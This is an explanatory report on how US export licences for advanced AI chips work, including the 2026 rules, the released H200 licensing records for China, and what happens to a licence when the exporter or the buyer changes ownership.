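# Export approvals for AI chips when the approved company changes hands

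## What the controls cover, and what a change of control is

The United States controls exports of advanced AI chips, and exporters need the government's approval before shipping them to many foreign buyers. The approval usually names the exporter, the company that will receive the chips, or both. But companies change owners, merge and break up, sometimes halfway through a delivery. Suppose an American manufacturer has approval to send 10,000 chips to a data-centre operator in Malaysia, and a Japanese group buys the operator after the first 4,000 have arrived. Whether the manufacturer may still ship the remaining 6,000 depends on the kind of approval, the legal form of the purchase and, often, where the new owner has its headquarters.

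### The agency and the chips it controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, grants the approvals. It writes and enforces export controls on commercial goods and on dual-use goods, which are civilian products that also have military uses. Its rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), parts 730 to 774 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Its main authority to issue them comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

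The EAR cover shipments out of the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers (in-country), which are changes of end use or end user within a single foreign country. A server can therefore need a new approval when its end user changes, even if it isn't moved.

Controlled products carry an Export Control Classification Number. The two that matter most for AI are 3A090, which covers chips, and 4A090, which covers computers and servers containing them. Nvidia's H200, a processor for training and running AI models, falls under 3A090.a, and a server built around it falls under 4A090.a. The final letter marks a performance tier, with ".a" for the strongest chips and ".b" for a weaker tier that the EAR also control. Some equipment containing AI chips is classified elsewhere, for instance under 5A002, the entry for encryption products. The EAR put such equipment in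 special ".z" paragraphs so that the chip rules still apply to it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) confirms that the term "advanced computing items" covers all of these.

The government's stated reason for the controls is that a buyer with large amounts of computing power can train and run models that help with weapons of mass destruction, coordinated cyber-espionage or disinformation. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives this reason in its newest rule on the subject, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). (The rule uses "SI", for "super intelligence", instead of "AI" because an executive order changed the official term.) The law firm Morrison Foerster gives a broader motive in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design*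 (2026). It describes the controls as part of an economic as well as a military contest, in which Washington wants to limit the computing power that companies headquartered in China can obtain. On either account, BIS has reason to care who owns the buyer, since an owner can decide who uses the machines.

### Where an exporter needs a licence in December 2026

The requirements changed on 19 November 2026, and a good deal of earlier guidance is now out of date. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced the first AI chip controls on 7 October 2022, and its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised them a year later. In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule extended the licence requirement for the strongest chips to the whole world. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, but the worldwide requirement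 stayed in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) for another eighteen months, so exporters had to read the rule alongside a separate announcement about how much of it would be enforced. The November rule removes the worldwide requirement and replaces it with narrower ones.

Most of these controls depend on Country Groups, lists in the EAR that sort countries by the kind of concern they raise. Group D:1 lists countries that raise national security concerns, D:4 those that raise missile technology concerns, and D:5 those under a US arms embargo, including China. The United States treats countries in Groups A:5 and A:6 more favourably. A country can belong to several groups.

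| Destination or buyer | Position for the strongest chips and servers |
|---|---|
| Countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 | Exporter needs a licence, unless the country also belongs to A:5 or A:6 |
| United Arab Emirates | Exporter needs a licence, unless the recipients are UAE government agencies or companies on an approved list |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Exporter needs a licence, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter meets reporting duties |
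| Any foreign country, if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau | Exporter needs a licence |
| Any data centre that will supply large amounts of computing power to companies of that kind | Exporter needs a licence if it has knowledge of this use |

A sale to a German company that has a German parent and will use the chips itself falls under none of these rows. Other parts of the EAR could still apply, such as the Entity List, on which BIS names foreign parties that need a licence and often do not get one.

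The United Arab Emirates has its own row because of a July 2026 rule in the Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*. The rule moved the country from D:4 to A:5, which on its own would have freed it from the chip requirement. BIS did not want to exempt every buyer there, so it kept the requirement for the country and exempted the recipients it had approved. The five countries in the next row are listed because BIS sees a higher than normal risk that chips sent to them will end up elsewhere. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

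The requirement for buyers with a Chinese or other D:5 parent predates the November rule and has applied since 17 November 2023. In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reminded exporters that it was still in force, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). Some firms had apparently concluded otherwise. Tom's Hardware's article on the guidance, *US closes loophole*, relays a South China Morning Post report that Chinese AI companies had bought chips such as Nvidia's GB200 through subsidiaries in places like Malaysia. A single unnamed source put the total at hundreds of thousands of chips, so the figure is at best an order of magnitude. Tom's Hardware calls the practice a legal loophole that the guidance closed, but BIS maintains that the requirement never lapsed.

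The control in the data-centre row is new. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces the earlier position, that the EAR did not cover supplying computing power over a network, to a BIS opinion of January 2009. A Chinese company could therefore rent computing power in a third country from chips it could not import. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will supply such companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H200 rates below 21,000, so the threshold is equivalent to more than 570 of them, a small installation by industry standards. Morrison Foerster point out that the control also covers a later change of use, even if the party holding the chips took no part in the original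 sale. Data centres that already supplied such customers above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

Exporters can sometimes get a licence for chips that need one. BIS presumes it will refuse applications for most advanced chips going to China. Since 15 January 2026 it has considered some of them case by case, as *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (Flanagan, Strosnider and colleagues, 2026) explains. To qualify, the chips must be shipped from the United States and stay below set limits on performance and memory bandwidth. The H200 and AMD's MI325X are below those limits. BIS also promises case-by-case review under the new data-centre control.

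### Three forms of approval

Through an individual licence, the most specific form, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) authorises stated items, in stated quantities, for stated end uses and named parties. Under part 748 of the EAR, BIS's *Applications (classification, Advisory, and License) and Documentation*, only a person in the United States may apply for a licence to export from the United States, and the applicant must disclose every party to the transaction. The licensee is therefore normally the seller of the chips. The foreign buyer appears on the licence as ultimate consignee (the party that receives the goods), end user (the party that uses them), or often both. In the Malaysian example, the manufacturer holds the licence, not the company that changed hands.

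BIS can also approve a recipient in advance and list it, so that exporters may ship it the stated items without a new licence for each transaction. The older programme of this kind is for validated end-users (VEUs), foreign companies that BIS has vetted and named in the EAR. BIS created the newer list, for the UAE, in July 2026, in supplement no. 8 to part 740. It covers UAE government agencies, eight US companies (among them Microsoft, Oracle and OpenAI) and two Emirati companies, G42 and Core42, whose places expire on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. The entries for the US companies extend to their subsidiaries without naming them, so a local subsidiary could presumably lose coverage if it were sold to an outsider, even if its name and business stayed the same.

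A licence exception is a standing permission in the EAR for any transaction that meets published conditions. Exporters don't apply for it, and it usually names no company. The exporter checks the conditions, ships and keeps records. Strategic Trade Authorization, for example, allows exports of many controlled goods to favoured countries. Exceptions are more limited for AI chips than for most goods. If the buyer has a parent in Macau or a D:5 country, BIS accepts only the exceptions specified in section 740.2(a)(9)(ii) of the EAR.

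The boundaries between these forms are not always clear. In the Emirates, an exporter can use Strategic Trade Authorization only if the ultimate consignee and every end user are on the approved list, so there the exception does depend on names. Other shipments need no approval, such as chips for the Singapore subsidiary of a US company. If that subsidiary changes hands, the exporter has no document to consult and has to notice that the subsidiary no longer has the American parent that exempted the shipments.

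A licence or a list entry, by contrast, names a company. The exporter can check whether that company still exists and whether it is still the one that will receive the chips. The answer comes mostly from company law and depends on how the parties have structured the deal.

### Share purchase, merger and asset sale

A company is a legal person separate from its shareholders. It owns its servers, signs its contracts and holds its permits in its own name. A change of control is a transaction that gives the company a new controlling owner. The company may keep its servers, contracts and permits after the transaction, or it may lose them.

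In a share purchase, the buyer acquires the company's shares from the previous owners, and the entity named in an approval survives. If the Japanese group buys all the shares of the Malaysian operator, the operator remains the same legal person, with the same address and registration number, and only its shareholders change. A buyer can also gain control of the operator by purchasing the parent of its parent, without buying any of the operator's own shares. An exporter that looks only at its customer's paperwork may not notice.

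In a merger, one company, the survivor, typically takes over the property, contracts and debts of the other, which then ceases to exist. If the Malaysian operator merges into a subsidiary of the Japanese group and the subsidiary survives, the licence names a company that no longer exists. But American deal lawyers often use a reverse triangular merger, in which the acquirer sets up an empty company and merges it into the target. The target survives as a subsidiary of the acquirer, much as it would after a share purchase. An exporter can't tell from the word "merger" in a press release which company survived, and has to find out. That depends on the law of the place where the companies are registered, not on the EAR.

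In an asset sale, the company sells property rather than being sold itself. If the Malaysian operator sells its data centre and the 4,000 installed chips to a subsidiary of the Japanese group, the operator still exists and the licence still names it, but it no longer has the building meant for the other 6,000 chips. This is not strictly a change of control, since the operator's shareholders have not changed. It matters here because control of the chips has passed to a company that the licence does not mention, and the seller's continued existence does little to help that company.

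Mixed cases are common. A buyer may purchase a company's shares and merge it into one of its own companies a year later, so the named entity survives the acquisition but ceases to exist after the merger. A corporate group may also move a data centre from one subsidiary to another with no outside buyer involved. The same people remain in charge, but the servers now belong to a legal entity that BIS may not know about.

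## How a licence for AI chips is granted to named parties

Suppose the American manufacturer applies today for a licence to send its 10,000 chips to the Malaysian operator. It needs one because Malaysia is one of the five countries that BIS singled out in November 2026 and neither the operator nor its parent is American. If BIS approves the application, the licence will cover little beyond what the manufacturer described in it. If the operator is later sold, the effect on the licence will therefore depend partly on how the manufacturer filled in the form, perhaps years earlier.

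### The parties and their owners

Besides the exporter, the ultimate consignee and the end user, an application can name a purchaser and an intermediate consignee. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 748* defines both roles. The purchaser is the foreign party that contracts to buy the chips. The intermediate consignee, often a forwarding agent or a bank, takes possession of them in transit as an agent for another party.

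One company can fill several of these roles, and the Malaysian operator would probably be purchaser, ultimate consignee and end user. But corporate groups often divide the work. A holding company in Kuala Lumpur might sign the contract while one subsidiary takes delivery of the servers and another runs the data centre. These are three separate legal persons, and the manufacturer should name them all. If it is unsure whether a company counts as a party, it should still disclose the company and explain what that company will do.

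The provisions on parties require names, addresses and functions, but not a list of each party's shareholders. But the exporter has to find out where the buyer's ultimate parent is headquartered, because that affects whether a licence is needed and how the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews the application. Under its November 2026 rule, BIS also expects chip exporters to investigate any direct or indirect ownership of their customers by persons in D:5 countries or Macau. BIS officials can do their own research too. The file on a buyer may therefore contain anything from its whole ownership chain to little more than a name and a street address.

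### Ninety days for a decision

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) registers an application when it enters a complete filing into its electronic system, and the time limits run from that day. The agency's *Part 750* gives it nine days to check the chips' classification and ask for anything missing. Within those nine days, BIS must also return the application if no licence is necessary, decide it alone, or refer it to other departments.

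The Departments of Defense, State and Energy may review any application, though they can waive review of types that do not concern them. Energy deals mainly with nuclear proliferation. Defense and State have the more obvious interest in AI chips, which BIS controls partly for reasons of regional stability. A department has 30 days from the referral to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. It must give reasons for recommending denial and cite their legal basis. BIS treats a department that misses the deadline as having no objection.

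When the departments disagree, the application moves up through a series of committees:

| Stage | Time allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| BIS processes and refers the application | 9 days | 9 days |
| Departments make recommendations | 30 days | 39 days |
| Chair of the Operating Committee decides | 14 days | 53 days |
| A department appeals, and the Advisory Committee on Export Policy votes | 5 + 11 days | 69 days |
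| A dissenting department appeals, and the Export Administration Review Board votes | 5 + 11 days | 85 days |
| A dissenting department appeals to the President | 5 days | 90 days |

The steps add up to 90 days, the period within which BIS must settle an application or send it to the President. Only a Senate-confirmed official, or someone acting in such a post, can take a case to the Advisory Committee, and only the head of a department can appeal to the Review Board, which the Secretary of Commerce chairs. A dispute about one Malaysian data centre could in theory reach the cabinet in about ten weeks.

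In practice, the 90-day period can take much longer because BIS doesn't count some delays. It excludes time that the applicant agrees to spend on questions or on negotiating conditions, time spent obtaining assurances from a foreign government, and time for most pre-licence checks, in which officials verify the recipient's identity and reliability. An Nvidia spokesman said the review and licensing of its H200 chips for China took more than half a year, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

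Before BIS denies an application, it must send the applicant a notice of its intention to deny, with its reasons and any changes that would lead it to reconsider. The applicant has 20 days to respond. BIS can also approve part of an application, so an exporter that asks for 10,000 chips may get a licence for 4,000, or one that excludes a particular end user.

### What the licence authorises

Under section 750.7(a)(1) of the EAR, a licence covers "the item(s), end-use(s), and parties described in the license application" and in any letters of explanation, unless a condition narrows it. The application therefore remains part of the approval after BIS grants it. If the manufacturer described a cloud service for Malaysian banks, that is the end use BIS approved. A sister company of the operator has no approval if the application doesn't mention it, even if the same managers run both companies.

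Licence conditions can add duties such as reporting, or limit what a particular party may do. The licensee is responsible for the proper use of the licence. It must tell the other parties what the licence covers and send them, in writing, the conditions that apply to them. Some licences also require the licensee to obtain their written acknowledgement. The Malaysian operator should therefore have a record of its own obligations, although the manufacturer holds the licence.

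BIS limits physical goods by both number and dollar value. The exporter may exceed the dollar value by up to 10 per cent until the full quantity has shipped, but may not exceed the quantity. With a licence for 10,000 chips worth $300 million, the manufacturer could normally ship up to 10,000 chips for as much as $330 million. Licences generally last four years, which is ample time for a data-centre company to change hands, and BIS can allow longer for a multi-year project.

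BIS relies on what the applicant tells it when it grants a licence. A false or misleading statement, or the concealment of a material fact, makes the licence void from the date of issue, so even shipments already made would lack authorisation. For example, the manufacturer might know when it applies that the operator has already agreed to the Japanese takeover, and conceal this. BIS could then treat the licence as void if it considered the takeover material. Different rules apply if an honest application is followed by an unexpected takeover.

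### The approvals for G42 and Humain

In November 2025 the Commerce Department announced two of the largest approvals for AI chips that it has made public. It authorised exports to G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, and Humain, an AI company in Saudi Arabia. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, which are from a newer generation than the H200. The department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* describes the approvals as a follow-up to AI partnership agreements with the two countries.

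The statement is four paragraphs long and leaves out most of what a licence would contain. It names the two buyers but no exporter, subsidiary, data centre or end use. The word "equivalent" suggests that other models could count towards the limit, but there is no conversion rate. On conditions, Commerce discloses only that both companies must meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", that BIS "is engaging with the companies" about them and that it will monitor compliance. The present tense suggests that officials were still settling some details when they made the announcement. Nothing in it indicates what would happen if G42 or Humain acquired a new owner. (G42's temporary place on the list of approved UAE buyers is a separate approval.)

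Outsiders can't fill in the missing details because section 1761(h) of the Export Control Reform Act makes licence information confidential, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Information to Accompany House Foreign Affairs Committee document* (2023) explains. Under part 748, only the Secretary of Commerce or the under secretary who heads BIS can approve its public release.

Congress has privileged access to licensing information. The chair or senior minority member of a relevant committee can demand licence applications and other information that Commerce has collected in administering the EAR, according to the office of Congressman Gregory Meeks. Meeks and Senator Elizabeth Warren made such a demand over chip sales to China. In 2023, BIS supplied data on licences involving Chinese companies on the Entity List at the request of Michael McCaul, then chairman of the House committee.

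Confidentiality makes it harder for a buyer to check the approvals of a company that depends on American chips. No public register lists the Malaysian operator's approvals, so the Japanese group has to ask the operator or the manufacturer that holds the licence. A thorough answer depends on whether the manufacturer passed on the conditions properly.

### The January 2026 rule for China

The conditions for one class of licences are public because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote them into a rule. On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that the United States would let Nvidia's H200 and similar products go to approved customers in China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January 2026. To qualify for case-by-case review, a chip must have a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth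 below 6,500 gigabytes per second. In November 2026, the Commerce Department still described the January rule as the basis of its H200 licensing.

A chip below both limits qualifies only if the exporter makes a long series of certifications, several of which protect American customers. The exporter must certify that the model is already on sale in the United States and that exports will not delay American orders or divert manufacturing capacity from them. The total processing performance of the model's exports to China and Macau may not exceed half that of the chips shipped for use in the United States. For example, if American customers had received a million H200s, exporters could send at most 500,000 to China and Macau.

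Other certifications concern the buyer and its customers. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military, military-intelligence or weapons uses, and that no party to the deal is on the Entity List. The ultimate consignee must screen its customers so that prohibited users cannot reach the chips over a network, and the exporter must describe the screening procedure and the site's physical security to BIS. If the buyer rents out computing power, it needs BIS authorisation to give an undisclosed end user the weights (the numerical values that encode what a model has learned) of models trained on the chips.

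The exporter must also list intended remote users in China, Russia, Iran and five other places, along with users elsewhere whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of those places. For a Chinese cloud company, the list could include most of its customers. BIS therefore receives the names and some ownership information of companies that will never take delivery of a chip.

Finally, an independent laboratory has to test samples from every shipment before it leaves the United States. The laboratory must be American, with no financial stake in any party to the deal and no controlling parent in a D:5 country or Macau. Chips made abroad therefore have to enter the United States first and incur a 25 per cent import duty, as ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* notes. The duty is linked to Trump's demand for a quarter of the revenue.

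BIS kept the presumption of denial for buyers outside China and Macau whose parent is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) gives the example of a customer in Singapore with a Chinese parent, which could expect a refusal. A Chinese group thus has a better chance of obtaining H200s for a subsidiary in Beijing than for one in Singapore, presumably because BIS regards purchases through third countries as a way around its controls.

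### The licence records released in November 2026

On 19 November 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released records of licensing decisions on Nvidia's and AMD's applications to sell chips to China. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) calls this the most detailed public disclosure in the history of the Export Control Reform Act. The committee said the act permits disclosure when withholding the data would be against the national interest. Shepardson and Freifeld of Reuters reported in July that Commerce had given Congress a confidential list of H200 applications and their status.

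The records include a BIS summary dated 11 May 2026. According to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026), companies applied to sell 3,444,160 H200, MI325X or similar chips to China from December 2025 to May 2026, and BIS approved 879,868 of them, about a quarter, across 21 applications. Nvidia filed its largest publicised request, to send 445,000 H200s to Tencent, on 19 December 2025, almost four weeks before the January rule took effect.

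EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists these approvals from the tables:

| Buyer | Corporate group | Supplier | Chips approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba Group | Alibaba | Nvidia | 75,000 |
| Beijing Bytedance Technology | ByteDance | Nvidia | 75,000 |
| Beijing Zitiao Network Technology | ByteDance | AMD | 75,000 |
| Tencent Technology | Tencent | Nvidia | 75,000 |
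| Oriental Power Holdings | Tencent | AMD | 75,000 |
| Beijing DiDi | DiDi | AMD | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | Kuaishou | AMD | 75,000 |
| Baidu | Baidu | Nvidia | 43,000 |
| BYD | BYD | Nvidia | 4,000 |

These entries total 572,000 chips, which leaves about 308,000 for buyers that EconoTimes doesn't mention. The repeated figure of 75,000 looks like the most that each buyer can get from each manufacturer. If so, a group could double its allowance by buying from both, as ByteDance and Tencent did.

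AMD's approvals were for Beijing Zitiao, a wholly owned subsidiary of ByteDance, and Oriental Power, a wholly owned subsidiary of Tencent. Under section 750.7(a)(1), an approval for Oriental Power doesn't extend to the rest of the Tencent group unless AMD also described those companies in its application. The committee nevertheless counts both Tencent approvals towards a single total of 150,000. A combined total is sensible for judging how much computing power Tencent may obtain, but the legal permission belongs to specific companies in the group, and Tencent could sell one of them.

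Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, took the one-in-four ratio as evidence that BIS wasn't approving everything exporters asked for, but Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, said BIS seemed to approve licences "with little scrutiny". The ratio doesn't show who is right, because an exporter that expects BIS to cut its request has a reason to ask for more than it needs.

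According to the committee, every Nvidia and AMD application listed the risk of diversion as "low". But some of Nvidia's applications named Maginfra and New Matrix, two Chinese firms that Mast describes as fake companies and suspected smuggling fronts. The New York Times had found that they had empty offices and links to companies under sanctions, according to Inquisitr, and neither firm answered CNBC's questions. It is less clear whether BIS approved sales to them. Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* treats them as approved buyers, but Mast spoke of what it would mean "if" BIS had approved them. If BIS did approve them, its checks missed problems that reporters later found by visiting an address.

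As of 11 May, BIS listed the approved licences as "Approved, not shipped". Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told the committee in July that shipments had begun but were "very few". *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips* (Moon, 2026) cites a Financial Times report from August that each company had received 10,000 chips. Nvidia later reported $2.4 billion in quarterly revenue from H200 and related sales in China. If all of that came from 20,000 chips, each would have sold for $120,000, several times the usual price of an H200, so Nvidia probably delivered more. It has since stopped shipping H200s to China.

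Even the size of the allowances is uncertain. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that ByteDance and Tencent have allowances of up to 100,000 chips each, but the BIS tables list 75,000 Nvidia chips for each company. BIS may have issued further licences after May, or one of the figures may be wrong. Outsiders can't tell which without another release from Congress or Commerce.

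Four of the buyers, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of Chinese military companies. Together they account for 272,000 of the approved chips, or 31 per cent. The Pentagon added some recipients to the list only after BIS had approved their licences, according to a Bloomberg Law report that Inquisitr cites. The certifications in the January rule refer to the Entity List and to the EAR's own definitions of military end users but not to the Pentagon's list, so the designation does not automatically contradict them. It could still be evidence that a buyer meets one of those definitions.

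Press accounts of the release mention no licence that BIS changed because of a later designation, and the 11 May tables could not include any change made after that date. BIS can revise or revoke a licence without notice, and a decision to do so against any of these buyers would normally be as confidential as the licence.

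## What happens to a licence when a company named on it is sold

The company sold may be the exporter that holds the chip licence or the foreign company that receives the chips. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) set out a procedure for transferring a licence from one exporter to another. For the foreign company, they contain only a paragraph on name changes, and lawyers can disagree about how it affects a licence already in use.

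### Transferring the exporter's licence

If the American manufacturer sells its server business to another American company that wants to complete the deliveries, the licence doesn't automatically pass to the new company. *§ 750.10 Transfers of licenses for exports*, part of the Export Administration Regulations, requires the licensee to get written approval from the Bureau of Industry and Security before transferring a licence to anyone else. The new holder must be subject to US jurisdiction and take over full responsibility for controlling the shipment out of the country. It must also be a principal party in interest, which normally means the seller or the buyer of the goods and not a forwarder. A foreign acquirer could presumably meet the jurisdiction test by putting the export business into a US subsidiary.

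BIS approves only one transfer per licence. If a competitor absorbs the licensee and another company later absorbs the competitor, the second buyer has to apply for its own licence. The procedure also covers only exports from the United States, so a company can't transfer a licence to reexport chips from a warehouse in Singapore to Malaysia.

Both companies have to write a letter. The licensee explains why it wants the transfer and what facts make it necessary. It lists the licences it wants to transfer, or states that it wants to transfer all of them and gives the total number, and it lists any pending applications. It also identifies the legal document behind the change, such as a merger certificate, with its effective date and the state where the parties filed it.

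In the other letter, the new holder confirms that it meets the conditions, names any foreign company for which it is acting as agent, and certifies that it will keep the records of the order and comply with the EAR. If it is acquiring all or a substantial part of the licensee's business, it must also certify that the legal authority for the change requires it to fulfil the licensee's obligations under the licensed transactions. The reporting duties therefore pass to the acquirer along with the right to ship.

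Each letter must disclose whether anyone is paying for the transfer. BIS doesn't prohibit payment, but the disclosure presumably helps it notice when a company is selling a licence rather than a business.

The licensee keeps the licence while BIS considers the request. If BIS refuses, the licensee can return the licence, or keep using it if it still has the legal and operational capacity to meet its responsibilities. A manufacturer that has already handed over its warehouses and export staff might not have that capacity, and then neither company could ship.

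The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Website Notice on Transfers of Licenses* (February 2009) reminds licensees that a transfer request has to come from the licensee, so one that will cease to exist in a merger must make the request before that happens. The surviving company can't make it afterwards.

The export lawyer Clif Burns (2009) suspected that a particular case had prompted the notice, and speculated that a company had discovered its merger partner's licences too late and received a refusal from BIS. Burns thought such a refusal would put form over substance, since the surviving company could supply almost everything the licensee's letter has to contain. Burns still advised companies to look for export licences before completing an acquisition.

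A licensee that will cease to exist in a merger has to write to BIS before then, but its letter must already identify the document that will bring about the merger and the date that document takes effect. Section 750.10 sets no deadline for BIS to answer. If the merger takes effect while BIS is still considering the request, the old licensee no longer exists and the new company doesn't yet hold the licence. To avoid a gap in deliveries, the companies need BIS's approval before they merge.

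### When the exporter survives under a new owner

If an investor buys the manufacturer's shares, the manufacturer remains the licensee, so there is no other party to receive the licence. The 2009 notice suggests that a manufacturer that survives and keeps exporting can carry on as before, because BIS wrote that a change in the licensee's ownership "may result in a change to the license" if the licensee no longer exists or no longer exports. The law firm Barnes Richardson's *BIS Issues Advisory Opinion concerning Transfers of Export Licenses* (2009) treats the notice as an advisory opinion, and BIS posted it in the advisory opinions section of its website. But the notice is three paragraphs long and doesn't state outright that a surviving licensee doesn't need to do anything.

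Section 750.7(c)(2)(iv), which BIS seems to have added five years later, makes this less certain. It treats a change in the ownership of "a person on the license" as a material change, after which the licensee should apply again. The exporter is one of the persons on a licence, so the provision, read literally, would require a manufacturer with a new owner to submit a new application for every licence it was still using.

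BIS set no threshold for a change in ownership in this provision. The phrase can't sensibly include ordinary share trading, because Nvidia would then need new licences every day its shares traded. BIS seems to have meant something much closer to a purchase of the whole company, since it mentions mergers and acquisitions. An acquirer of a large chip exporter would be wise to ask BIS for its view in writing before completing the purchase.

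### Changes to the buyer's name, address and owners

A company that buys chips cannot use the transfer procedure, because it has no licence to transfer. The exporter has to consult the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 750.7 Issuance of licenses* instead, which lists eleven changes that BIS considers non-material. Most concern prices, routes and technical details. The table shows how the section treats the changes most likely to affect a data-centre company.

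| Change | What the exporter has to do |
|---|---|
| Purchaser or ultimate consignee moves to another address in the same country | Nothing |
| Another intermediate consignee in the destination country handles the goods | Nothing, unless the change involves a consolidated shipment |
| Chips go to a different end user that the licence already lists by name and location | Nothing, unless a licence condition prevents it |
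| A company on the licence changes its name but not its owners or legal status | Obtain BIS's written approval of the new name |
| A company on the licence changes owners, merges or changes its legal status | A new application "should be submitted" |

For any other change to the licence that isn't on the list, the exporter needs a replacement licence.

A name change is quicker to approve than a new licence. The licensee requests an advisory opinion from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which has 30 days to answer under part 750, compared with up to 90 for a licence application. The licensee must write on its own letterhead, even if the company that changed its name is its customer. It gives the licence numbers, the old and new names and the date of the change. It must also state whether there has been a merger, acquisition or other change in ownership or legal status, and confirm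 that it will share BIS's answer with everyone on the licence.

Once the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approves the name change, the exporter can ship under the old licence. BIS's *§ 758.4 Use of export license* requires the exporter to enter the new name in its electronic export filing, followed by "f.k.a." (formerly known as) and the original name. BIS's *Part 758* requires the filing to match the licence otherwise, and a false statement in it can be a violation. An exporter whose customer has changed its name without BIS's approval therefore has no safe way to complete the form, because the new name doesn't match the licence and the customer no longer uses the old one.

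A takeover that doesn't change the customer's name creates no such mismatch. The exporter can fill in the same form as before, and nothing in it would cause the government's system to reject it. The filings are therefore more likely to reveal a change of name than a change of owner, although BIS is usually more interested in the owner.

The short procedure is available only if the company's ownership and legal status haven't changed since BIS issued the licence. Suppose an American group buys a foreign data-centre company in 2026, doesn't tell BIS, and renames the company after itself in 2028. The exporter can't use the short procedure for the new name, and an honest request would disclose the acquisition two years late.

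The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) probably added this procedure on 5 June 2014. The companion provision on shipping under a new name is in section 758.4, which BIS has amended only twice since 2000. *Editorial Corrections to the Export Administration Regulations* (February 2013) fixed spelling mistakes and updated the agency's mailing address, so the provision probably came from the second amendment, *Corrections and Clarifications to the Export Administration Regulations* (2014). That rule also amended section 758.1, which now contains the exception for approved names.

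BIS presented the 2014 rule as a set of corrections and clarifications, as the rule's title suggests. Most of them were to six rules from the previous year and a half. If BIS also saw the text on ownership as a correction or clarification, it may have thought it was writing down an existing practice. That would weaken an exporter's argument that before 2014 nobody had to reapply after a sale, but it wouldn't explain what BIS believed the practice was.

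### Three readings of the rule on changes of ownership

Section 750.7 doesn't state whether the exporter may keep using the licence after the buyer's ownership changes. The licence might continue, become unusable until BIS approves the transaction again, or lapse on the day of the sale.

The argument that a licence remains valid after a sale starts from company law. A licence covers the parties described in the application, and a buyer whose shares are sold is still the same legal person, with the same contract and the same machines. BIS also wrote only that a new application "should" follow, although it used "must" elsewhere in the section, for example for the applicant's duty to inform the other parties of the licence's scope. The same part of the EAR provides that a licence expires on a stated date, is void if someone obtained it by deception, and can be revoked, but it has no similar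 clause for a licence whose buyer has a new owner.

The main obstacle to the argument that the licence continues is the list of permitted changes, which doesn't include a change of owner. An exporter that wants to make a change not on the list "will need to submit" a replacement licence, which is firmer language than "should". BIS also calls a change in ownership a material change "to the license", so it evidently regards the owner as part of what it approved, whether or not the licence names the owner. That weakens the reply that the requirement covers only changes to the licence itself, whose text a takeover leaves unchanged. The argument for continuation is weaker still if the manufacturer described the buyer's owners in its application, because the buyer no longer fits that description after the sale.

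On a stricter reading, the licence still exists but the exporter can't use it until BIS approves the new arrangement. This reading makes better sense of the provision as a whole, since a new application would have little purpose if the old licence still covered all the undelivered chips. It also fits how BIS makes decisions, because BIS considers each party's reliability and any intelligence it has about them. A new owner can replace the managers and choose different customers, so an assessment made two years earlier may be of very little use after the sale.

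The word "should" may matter less than it seems to. The sentence applies when BIS has refused a name change or when the licensee concludes that a material change has occurred. The exporter can't use the short procedure in either case, and BIS may have meant only that the exporter should use the ordinary application form instead. If so, the word isn't evidence either that the old licence remains usable or that shipping is banned.

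The view that the licence lapses automatically has the least support. BIS left it to the licensee to determine whether there has been a material change, which would be odd if the licence had already ended. BIS also requires a new application when it has only refused a new name, and since a refusal presumably doesn't cancel a licence, the need for a new application doesn't imply that the old licence has ended. Automatic lapse would also be hard to apply. If an investor raised its stake in a data-centre company from 45 to 55 per cent, the exporter would have to know whether that counted as a change in ownership before it could tell whether it still had a licence.

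The most convincing reading is therefore that the exporter must wait for BIS, though its decisive step is an inference. The 2009 notice doesn't help, because it is about the licensee. The comments by Burns and Barnes Richardson are also about the licensee, and they predate the 2014 rule.

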